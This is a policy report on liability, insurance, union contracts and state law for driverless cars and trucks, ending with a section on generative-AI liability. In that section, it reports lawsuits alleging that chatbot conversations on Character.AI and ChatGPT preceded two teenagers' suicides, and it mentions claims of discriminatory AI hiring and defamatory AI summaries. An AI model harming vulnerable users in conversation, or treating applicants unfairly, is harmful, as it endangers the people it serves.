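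Waymo's service still has technical and financial limits that have little to do with the law. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and that its California rides fell during the pause. Rides recovered to 1.53 million in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter carried no passenger, and remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

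### Who pays when nobody is driving

As cars become more automated, the blame for a crash shifts gradually from the driver to the car's maker or operator. Engineers rate a car's automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the system does all the driving within a limited area and the occupants are only passengers.

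When a car has no human driver, the claim goes to the company that runs it. Some states specify this by law. Texas, for example, treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when it enforces traffic rules. An injured person could argue that the company was negligent, because the car did something a careful driver would not have done, or that the software was defective. A defect claim usually requires experts to examine the software and propose a better design, which can cost more than the compensation for a minor injury.

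A robotaxi company that owns its cars and writes its software faces claims both as owner and as software maker, so it has little reason to dispute which applies. Liability is harder to settle for cars sold to the public, because the owner, the maker and a software supplier may each blame the others. The owner's insurer might pay the victim and then have to sue the maker to recover the money.

### What the insurance claims show

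Insurers' records are a useful measure of safety because they cover the crashes that somebody had to pay for. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers. Waymo (2023) announced the first comparison, in which its cars had driven 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix without an injury claim. Human drivers have about one injury claim per million miles, so they would have had about four over that distance, with about a 2% chance of having none.

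A later comparison covered 25.3 million miles and also included Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

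Waymo's two injury claims are a small sample, but the gap with human drivers is too large to be luck. A 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims. Even if chance kept Waymo's count low, its expected number could hardly have been above seven, about 70% fewer than for human drivers.

The choice of comparison group is a larger source of uncertainty than chance. The human figures came from drivers insured in the same zip codes, who did not necessarily drive on the same roads or at the same hours as Waymo's cars. Some injury claims also arrive years after a crash. Both companies had an interest in the results, since Waymo supplied the claims data and employed some of the authors, and Swiss Re sells insurance. Deaths are still too rare to compare. The United States has about one traffic death per 80 million miles driven, so even 300 million miles would normally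 produce only about four.

Jang found 648 Waymo crashes in a federal database over 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles, about 13 times the rate of claims. The database includes crashes that other drivers caused and many that led to no claim. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the rate for all companies fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. A June 2025 change in the federal reporting rules, which exempted some crashes with minor property damage, may explain part of the fall.

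### Why driverless cars are hard to insure

A driverless fleet in a new city has little of the accident record that insurers use to price human drivers, and each software update can change how the cars drive. Actuaries usually handle thin data by combining a city's own record with the average for similar risks:

estimate = Z × (city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (average rate), where Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is the number of miles at which the insurer would give the city's record and the average equal weight. K is large when crashes are rare and cities differ little.

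Jang estimated that Z, the weight given to a city's own crash record, ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 across Waymo's four established areas, with the highest value for the best-documented city. Suppose the average is 5.6 crashes per million miles and a city has had only 4. At Z = 0.46 the insurer would assume 4.9, and at Z = 0.12 it would assume 5.4. A safe fleet therefore pays too much for insurance until it has driven enough miles to show that it is safe.

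Jang proposes giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic, and calculates that the method's advantage would become detectable at about twelve cities. Waymo passed twelve cities in September 2026, though it has only dozens of cars in some of them. It more than doubled its number of cities in 2026 before insurers had such a method, so the difficulty of pricing its insurance probably raised its premiums but did not stop it from expanding.

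### What the states require

By July 2026, 38 states had insurance provisions for operating or testing automated vehicles, according to *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a report for the Connecticut legislature. None set a minimum above $10 million, and 19 required no more cover than they do for an ordinary car. Many states also accept a deposit, a bond or proof that the company can pay claims itself.

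IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table from a research institute that auto insurers fund, shows such requirements in only 33 states. It lists none for Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota or Oregon, though Smith's count includes some of these states because of executive orders or testing rules.

Most of the states that require $5 million or more do so only for testing. California is the main exception, because its $5 million minimum also applies to commercial service. The table below lists the minimums from Smith beside Herger's figures for the size of Waymo's fleets. It leaves out the cars in San Diego and Tampa, where service had just begun.

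| State | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Minimum cover per crash |
|---|---|---|
| California | more than 2,100 | $5 million |
| Arizona | more than 500 | $50,000 for injuries, $15,000 for property |
| Texas | more than 450 | $60,000 for injuries, $25,000 for property |
| Florida | more than 250 | $1 million |
| Georgia | more than 200 | $300,000 for injuries, $50,000 for property |
| Tennessee | more than 100 | $50,000 for injuries, $25,000 for property |
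| Colorado | dozens | $50,000 for injuries, $15,000 for property |

More than half of Waymo's cars are in California, the state with the highest insurance minimum. The $5 million requirement did not keep the largest operator away, but this does not show that a high minimum is harmless, because Waymo has its headquarters there and the state has large, wealthy cities.

By a rough calculation, raising Waymo's insurance cover in California from $1 million to $5 million would cost little compared with the losses of its division at Alphabet. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, each Waymo car in the state drives about 63,000 miles a year. At two injury claims per 25.3 million miles, one car would have such a claim about once in 200 years. If Waymo would carry the first $1 million of cover anyway, and one injury claim in ten used up all of the next $4 million, the expected cost of the extra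 cover would be $2,000 per car a year. If the insurer charged two and a half times as much because it has so little data, the extra cover would cost $10.5 million a year for the 2,100 cars. That is about 0.13% of the division's losses, which are running at $8.2 billion a year.

The cost would matter more to a company near breaking even. If a robotaxi costs $150,000 a year to run and that cost falls by 10% a year, another $5,000 a year delays profitability by nearly four months. A start-up with ten cars and no safety record might pay several times as much per car.

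The opposite criticism is that the minimums are far too low to pay for a serious injury. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, August 2026) reported that a Florida appeals court had upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. Law360's *Ga. Panel Upholds $8.5M Verdict Over Diabetic Driver Crash* reported that a Georgia court had upheld an $8.5 million verdict against a trucking company whose driver had a medical emergency. The Texas minimum for injuries would pay less than 1% of the Georgia verdict.

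Verdicts that make the news are much larger than typical ones, and a company the size of Alphabet can pay them regardless of its insurance. Low insurance minimums mainly put at risk people injured by a small company, which could go bankrupt and leave most of the award unpaid. Since high limits seem to add little to the cost of a safe fleet, a state could raise its minimum substantially without delaying deployment much.

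### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber kept the car's automatic emergency braking off while its own driving system was in control and relied on a human operator to brake, but the operator was watching a television program on her phone.

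Uber immediately stopped its road tests in every city, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there eight days after the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December, after a nine-month break. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in the combined company.

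Lawsuit risk was therefore the least important factor. The technical failure and Uber's poor supervision of its operators caused the halt, and loss of trust prolonged it. The sale had more to do with money than with the crash, because the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and Uber was under pressure to make a profit during the pandemic.

### Cruise after October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which GM controlled. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then began to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because it had not detected that she was underneath.

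Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed a poor internet connection during the meetings, bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

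According to press reports, Cruise settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million. It also paid about $2.1 million in penalties to state and federal authorities. Even at the upper figure, the total of about $14 million was roughly 0.14% of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

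California's regulator did more than any court to halt Cruise, but its order applied only in that state. Cruise also chose to stop in Texas and Arizona because it had lost the trust of officials and the public. GM might have kept funding Cruise if the business had been closer to making a profit. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco under the same laws, and its rides more than tripled in 2025. The suspension ended Cruise's service but not the spread of driverless taxis, though the loss of a competitor may have slowed it.

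### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with both sets of plaintiffs before the trial.

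In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. It was the first federal jury verdict over such a crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reported.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tesla blamed McGee alone. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business and insurance groups contend that the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. They warn that the verdict will lead companies to leave out new safety features, because a jury may punish them for adding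 one and not others.

That warning has some support in the medical device studies, which found that companies introduced fewer new products during mass lawsuits. But the same studies found that the devices those companies did introduce were safer. Two of the three features in dispute would also have made it harder to misuse Autopilot. Tesla's conduct may also explain part of the award. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the trial judge sanctioned the company after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

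The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

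The verdict did not stop Tesla from expanding the small robotaxi service it had opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. If Tesla spread the whole $243 million over the 1.6 million or so cars it delivered in 2025, each would cost about $150 more. Other lawsuits pose a larger risk. Electrek counts up to $14.5 billion in lawsuits against the company, which would add almost $9,000 to each of those cars if Tesla had to pay all of it and recovered the money in a single year. Plaintiffs rarely win all they ask for, so the likely cost is much lower, though nobody can yet say by how much.

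A similar crash by a driverless car could cost its maker more in compensation. Tesla was not liable for about $86 million of the $129 million in compensation because McGee, the driver, was partly to blame, and a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. But the robotaxi's maker could not be accused of misleading a driver about how much attention to pay, which was central to the case against Tesla.

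### Countries that settled liability by law

Germany, like Britain, decided by statute who pays for automated vehicle crashes. German law has long made the keeper of a car, usually its owner, liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. A 2021 law allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human supervisor could switch them off remotely, and it kept the keeper liable. Germany had already doubled the limit on this liability for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. The keeper's insurer pays the victim and may try to recover the money from the maker.

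Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made a licensed company responsible for how each vehicle drives itself, and protected the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for that driving.

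The United States, where victims still rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, got driverless taxis before Germany or Britain. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in October 2020, before the German law passed. Germany has since approved some automated cars for private buyers, including a Mercedes that could drive itself in slow motorway traffic from 2022, but it has no driverless taxi service comparable to Waymo's. In October 2026, Waymo was still preparing to enter London, according to Hong.

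In Britain, the lack of an approval system held back driverless cars more than liability rules did. The 2018 act applied only to vehicles that the government had listed as able to drive themselves, and by 2025 the government had listed none. It expected the full approval system under the 2024 act to be ready only in late 2027, with trial services from 2026. If a company could otherwise have opened in London in August 2023, when Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, the lack of an approval system delayed service by about three years. The true delay was probably shorter, because London might have had to wait anyway. Until early 2026 Waymo served only six American metropolitan areas, although many other states already allowed driverless cars.

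## Automated vehicles: driver unions, contracts and state laws, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 an automated truck built by Otto, which Uber had recently bought, carried a load of beer 120 miles across Colorado while its driver sat in the sleeping berth. Driver unions have since tried to keep a person at the wheel, mostly by lobbying for laws. A contract binds only the employer that signs it, and most developers of driverless vehicles and most long-haul trucking companies have no union contract.

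Many truck drivers are self-employed, and federal labor law gives them no right to bargain for a contract that rules out driverless trucks. *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* (Riquelmy) reports that the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, counted more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California in a 2026 lawsuit. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) puts the figure at about 400,000 when the self-employed are included. A state law requiring a human driver would cover all of them. It would also bind non-union companies, which could otherwise take freight from a competitor whose contract ruled out driverless trucks.

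### Contracts at UPS and in city transit

The Teamsters' agreement with the parcel company UPS covers about 340,000 people. In the 2018 negotiations the union asked UPS to give up drones and driverless vehicles. The final contract instead requires UPS to give notice of such technology and bargain over its effects, and reserves for union members any new work that replaces their own. Terms like these can delay a driverless truck by months, but they did not keep UPS from hiring TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, to carry freight in Arizona in 2019 with safety drivers on board.

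Union contracts are better suited to city transit, because one agency usually runs all the buses and most of its drivers belong to a union. A 2023 California law requires transit agencies to notify the union in writing about automated vehicles and to begin bargaining within a set time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025), an analysis of a later bill. The law leaves the terms to each agency and its union. They have had little to bargain over so far, because California's current rules allow driverless transit vehicles only up to 14,001 pounds and 15 passengers, and an ordinary city bus weighs about twice that when empty.

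### California's ban on heavy trucks

California let companies test automated cars from 2014 and run them without a driver from 2018, but its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, the DMV did this at first for safety, because a heavier vehicle does more damage in a crash. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the ban partly to union objections about lost jobs. Developers could not test a heavy automated truck in the state even with a driver at the wheel. By 2024, 35 other jurisdictions had authorized such tests.

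In 2023 the Teamsters sponsored a California bill to require a human driver in heavy automated trucks for at least five more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued in *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) that the DMV already had the authority to write suitable rules and suspend permits. He also told the state's labor agency to recommend ways to limit job losses. He vetoed a nearly identical bill the next year, noting in *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) that California was the only state that still prohibited heavy automated trucks.

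A third bill, AB 33, would have banned driverless deliveries to homes and businesses, with a fine of up to $25,000 for each violation, but would have let driverless trucks travel between warehouses. The ban would also have covered small driverless vehicles, which California already allowed. Nuro, which had held a permit for driverless deliveries since 2020, would have had to stop making them because its vehicle has no room for a human operator. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 (Office of Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, 2025), but the Senate moved it to its inactive file that September (LegiScan, *CA AB33*).

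Requiring a human driver in an automated truck removes the wage saving and can also remove the time saving. Federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour rest. At 60 miles an hour, a driverless truck covers 1,000 miles in about 17 hours, while a truck with one driver takes about 27. If the operator in an automated truck must follow the same limits, the truck stops whenever the operator rests.

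The DMV lifted the ban on April 28, 2026. Under the new rules, a developer must test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run an ordinary commercial service, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Only 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. Driverless trucks still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, and they must avoid most roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less.

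In August 2026 California issued its first permits to test heavy self-driving trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (The Next Web). Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, each with a safety driver, mostly around its Mountain View office.

### How much of the gap was law

Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed vehicles to operate without a driver, and IIHS lists no driver requirement there or in Arizona. The legal gap between Texas and California was more than eight years. For most of that time, nobody had a truck that could operate regularly without a driver. TuSimple drove a truck about 80 miles in Arizona with nobody on board in December 2021, but it never ran a regular driverless service and began closing its American business two years later. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the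 early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects."

Aurora began hauling driverless freight on public highways in Texas in May 2025. By that fall it had five driverless trucks and had driven 100,000 driverless miles, according to Trucking Dive. Most of those trips carried an observer at Paccar's request. Aurora's chief executive said the observer was not required, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. In July 2026, Aurora introduced second-generation trucks designed to run without an observer, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). California had lifted its ban almost three months earlier.

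Kodiak began running driverless trucks in Texas in January 2025 for an oilfield supplier, Atlas Energy Solutions. But it expected to begin long-haul driverless service only in the second half of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

| Period | Driverless trucks on Texas highways | California's rule | Main obstacle in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to May 2025 | Legal, but none in regular service | Ban | Technology |
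| May 2025 to April 2026 | A few, mostly with observers | Ban | The ban |
| April 2026 to about mid-2027 | More trucks, with a model built to run without observers | Permits in stages | The permit process |

The mid-2027 date is an estimate. Five trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would cover 100,000 miles in 40 days. The first permits came about three and a half months after the rules. If a developer's miles in other states count toward the rest of the requirement, two 40-day stages of testing and two more permit waits of similar length would take nearly ten months from August 2026.

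California's rules would then account for about two years of the difference from Texas, one from the ban and one from the permit process. Technology accounts for the nearly eight years before that. Two years is close to the most the rules could have added, because Aurora would probably have started in Texas anyway and reached California later. Measured from July 2026, when Aurora introduced trucks built to run without an observer, the delay is less than a year.

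Unions caused only part of this delay. The DMV first adopted the ban for safety reasons, and none of the human-driver bills became law. Lobbying may have slowed the new rules, which took 39 months from the first public workshop to adoption. Newsom's 2023 veto had a larger effect, since the bill would have required a driver in California until about 2029, at least a year and a half beyond the estimated date.

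### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California (2026) announced that it had sued on procedural grounds to have the new rules repealed. California agencies must study the economic effects of any rule with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. The DMV estimated a cost of $5.8 million and did not do the study. The union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million, or almost $576 million with indirect effects.

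The union's estimate covers what developers would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. Its legal case therefore depends on the rules bringing investment and some new jobs to the state in the first year, although the union mainly objects to the later job losses. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market research group, opposes repeal but says the procedural complaint may have merit.

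If the court overturns the rules, the DMV could do the study and adopt them again. The last set took 20 months from draft to adoption, so repeating the process at that pace would raise the estimated delay from about two years to nearly four. Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor in 2026, promised to reverse the rules if elected. His Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, was unlikely to win, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). A governor who opposed driverless trucks could also sign the kind of bill that Newsom vetoed.

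### The arguments about jobs

The union's figure of 200,000 jobs at risk is the number of semi-truck drivers employed in California, not a forecast of job losses by a given year. The DMV said the rules were unlikely to eliminate any jobs in the state. That is plausible for the first year, when every truck needs a safety driver, but not for the whole life of the rules, because developers sell driverless trucks partly on the promise of needing fewer drivers.

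ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026) cites a projection that automated trucks will have 15% of the trucking market by 2035. In California, that share would be about 30,000 of the 200,000 trucking jobs. If 3% of drivers retire each year, about 48,000 will have left by then, so the industry could automate at that pace without layoffs, though with fewer openings for new drivers. If automation spread faster or was concentrated in long-haul work, some drivers who had expected to keep working would lose their jobs.

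Developers and trucking companies reply that the industry is short of drivers. The president of the American Trucking Associations, a trade group, told Congress that automated trucks would not displace drivers, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. A shortage would make layoffs less likely, but it does not guarantee that current drivers will get the jobs automation creates. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation confirmed with the DMV that the state accepts foreign driver's licenses for the remote staff who help automated vehicles, so companies could place some of those jobs abroad.

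### The arguments about safety

The Teamsters point out that a loaded semi-truck weighs up to 16 times as much as a robotaxi and travels at highway speed, and they cite Waymo's problems as a warning. In 2025 the developers' trade association told the legislature that its members had driven more than 70 million automated miles on American roads, and that the machines do not drive drunk, text or fall asleep.

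Most of the safety evidence on both sides comes from cars. Aurora's automated trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton. At the national average of about one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have about one chance in 180 of a fatal crash over that distance. A record of no deaths in Aurora's trucks would therefore be almost no evidence of how often they would kill someone. The insurance claims for Waymo's cars are much stronger evidence, but they come mainly from city driving, in vehicles that can stop in a far shorter distance than trucks.

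The committee's analysis of AB 33 also cites an IIHS estimate that automated vehicles would prevent only about a third of crashes by perceiving better than human drivers and never being drowsy or drunk. Preventing the rest would require vehicles that put safety ahead of speed and convenience. A developer can program a truck to do that, but customers who pay for fast delivery may not want it.

A human operator can prevent crashes only by paying attention, and Uber's operator in Tempe did not. Operators who watch a machine that almost never fails are likely to lose concentration. A law requiring a human driver therefore preserves jobs more reliably than it prevents crashes, though an operator could still place warning signs after a breakdown or talk to the police.

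Public opinion favors the unions. Teamsters California cites a poll in which four in five of the state's voters supported requiring a human operator in driverless trucks and delivery vehicles. In a national poll reported by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, 85% of people were concerned about driverless trucks, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements for automated vehicles would address their concerns. This suggests that many would accept rules that don't require a human driver.

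### Robotaxis in Boston and New York

In July 2026 IIHS listed five states that required a licensed driver in every automated vehicle: Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont. About a tenth of Americans live in these states. The disputes over robotaxis in Boston and New York City drew the most attention.

Waymo mapped Boston's streets in 2025. City councilors, supported by the Teamsters and other unions, then proposed an ordinance to require a human safety specialist in each car and a study of the effects on workers. In New York City, Waymo received permission in August 2025 to test up to eight cars with a specialist at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxi services elsewhere in the state, but dropped the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi and transit workers' unions had opposed it.

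The unions had an easier task in these states than in California. Existing rules required a driver, so opponents only had to prevent a change. In California the DMV could lift the truck ban on its own, so the unions needed a new law that the governor would sign.

The driver requirement has probably delayed robotaxis in Boston and New York by less than a year so far. Waymo had expanded to few cities before early 2026, and it might have left these two until later anyway because of their snow and dense traffic. But the requirement has no end date, so the delay will grow as Waymo runs out of easier cities.

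City governments often have little say. A 2024 California bill would have required local approval for robotaxi services, but it died in committee.

### Federal bills to override state rules

Congress could override these laws. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from setting their own performance standards for automated vehicles. The bill left out trucks over 10,000 pounds after lobbying by the Teamsters. The Senate never passed its own version.

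The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong of California introduced in 2025, would allow driverless trucks to carry freight between states and would override state laws that require a human on board. If it passed, a new ban in California would mainly affect freight that stays within the state. In August 2026, states were still writing the rules without federal regulation, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026).

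### When one state's ban slows the technology

A ban on driverless trucks in one state moves them to other states as long as developers have fewer trucks than those states can use. Aurora had five driverless trucks in late 2025, and Texas alone had work for many more. California's ban changed where the trucks drove but had little effect on how many there were. The ban will affect the number more as production grows. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to trucks, aimed to be equipping 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

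A ban also reduces the savings from automation on routes that cross the state line. The drive from Phoenix to Los Angeles is about 370 miles, roughly 150 of them in Arizona. If California requires a driver, a company must either hand the trailer to one near the border or send one the whole way, so it saves less on the Arizona part too. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that California is one of the country's largest markets for automated trucking, so many routes in the Southwest would lose part of their value.

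The effect on the technology as a whole comes mainly through the cost of research, which a developer has to recover from all the trucks it puts into service. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 trucks on the road to cover that cost, and its fleet grows by 50% a year. If a ban removes a share m of its customers from the start, it reaches 10,000 trucks later by

delay = ln(1/(1 − m))/ln(1.5)

A ban that removes 10% of customers causes a delay of about three months. If bans in several large states removed half of them, the delay would be about 20 months. The formula applies only if investors keep paying the developer's losses in the meantime. A developer that runs out of money during a delay of even a few months could lose its whole program, although a competitor might take over its routes.

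## Union clauses, liability and insurance for AI since 2023

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, reached offices after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few of the people whose work it might take over have a union contract, unlike the dockworkers and car workers of earlier decades. But their employers can be sued over its mistakes, and since 2025 American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from standard business policies. Firms have still adopted the software quickly, so any delay is more likely to affect how they use it than whether they use it.

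### Writers, actors and hotel workers

The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI does not count as a writer, and text it produces does not count as literary material. A studio may give a writer an AI draft, but it must disclose the draft's origin and cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. It also cannot require a writer to use AI.

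Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate a rough draft with AI for almost nothing, hire a writer to rewrite it, and save $60,000. With the rule, it pays the writer the full $100,000. This is a cost-raising rule because the studio may still use the draft if it thinks that will save time.

The staffing terms may protect more jobs than the AI terms do. Since 2023, a season of 13 or more episodes has generally needed at least six writers, however much of the work software could do. The renewed contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to a WGA summary, it extends a requirement to employ two writers in addition to the head writer during production to some pay-television and high-budget streaming series. These are blocking rules, like the one that kept firemen on diesel locomotives. The renewal keeps the 2023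 AI terms and also requires companies to tell the union when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but it gains no veto.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules requiring studios to get an actor's consent and pay the actor when they make a digital replica. Its 2026 contract also restricts synthetic performers, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes as AI creations that do not replicate a specific actor. Producers may use one only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital avatar, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. RedShark News reports that the union expects this test and an arbitration clause to confine synthetic performers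 to a few unusual cases.

The clause's effect depends on what an arbitrator accepts as additional value. If a lower cost were enough, the clause would stop almost nothing. If the synthetic performer has to do something no actor could, the clause bans it from most roles regardless of cost, for up to four years unless the parties renew the term. Studios also have a reason to wait because American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a studio might be unable to stop others from copying a performance created entirely by software.

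In 2023, hotel workers in Las Vegas negotiated contracts that provide $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology or AI eliminates a worker's job. For a worker with ten years' service who costs the hotel $60,000 a year, the $20,000 payment equals what the hotel saves in four months by eliminating the job. The 2025 port contract instead bans full automation.

Such terms cover few American workers. In 2024 unions represented 6.7% of private-sector employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If every private-sector union contract delayed AI by four years in the jobs it covered, and those jobs were as suitable for AI as others, the average delay across private employment would be about three months. Unions can affect more workers through legislation, as the Teamsters tried to do in California.

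### Suits over chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

American courts had never settled whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law defines a product mainly as a tangible object. Courts have often treated software as a service, or its content as expression, and neither is normally subject to strict liability. In May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case let product liability claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas in the conversations. By that reasoning, a missing age check resembles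 a missing guard on a punch press. The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and it does not bind other courts. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider the question.

Employers that use AI for office work face different claims. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several examples. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot gave him false information about bereavement fares. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant brought a class action alleging that hiring software discriminated against applicants.

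Employers were already liable for their clerks' mistakes, so AI adds to their legal costs only if it makes more mistakes than the clerks did or more expensive ones. If clerks make 50 mistakes a year and a chatbot makes 40, at $800 each, the employer saves $8,000. But a chatbot can repeat a false answer to every customer who asks, and those customers can combine their claims in one suit, so the employer could face a larger bill even with fewer mistakes.

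The employer also has less protection from lawsuits than it had in a factory, because customers and job applicants are outside the workers' compensation system and can sue it directly for full damages. It may then recover little from the AI company. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. Under such terms, a firm that pays $60,000 a year for the software and loses a $1 million suit would recover at most $60,000. The main exception is intellectual property, where several large developers promise to cover customers' losses.

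According to litigation data cited by CSIS, the cumulative number of American suits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting figure was small because few such products were on sale in 2021. The largest payment, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, concerned pirated books that the company had downloaded. Customers would pay this development cost only if Anthropic could pass it on in its prices.

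### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on the supplier's own servers. This settles by law a question that American courts left open. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

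The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the injured person has shown to be likely. The maker also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce after the sale, and cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability to an injured person.

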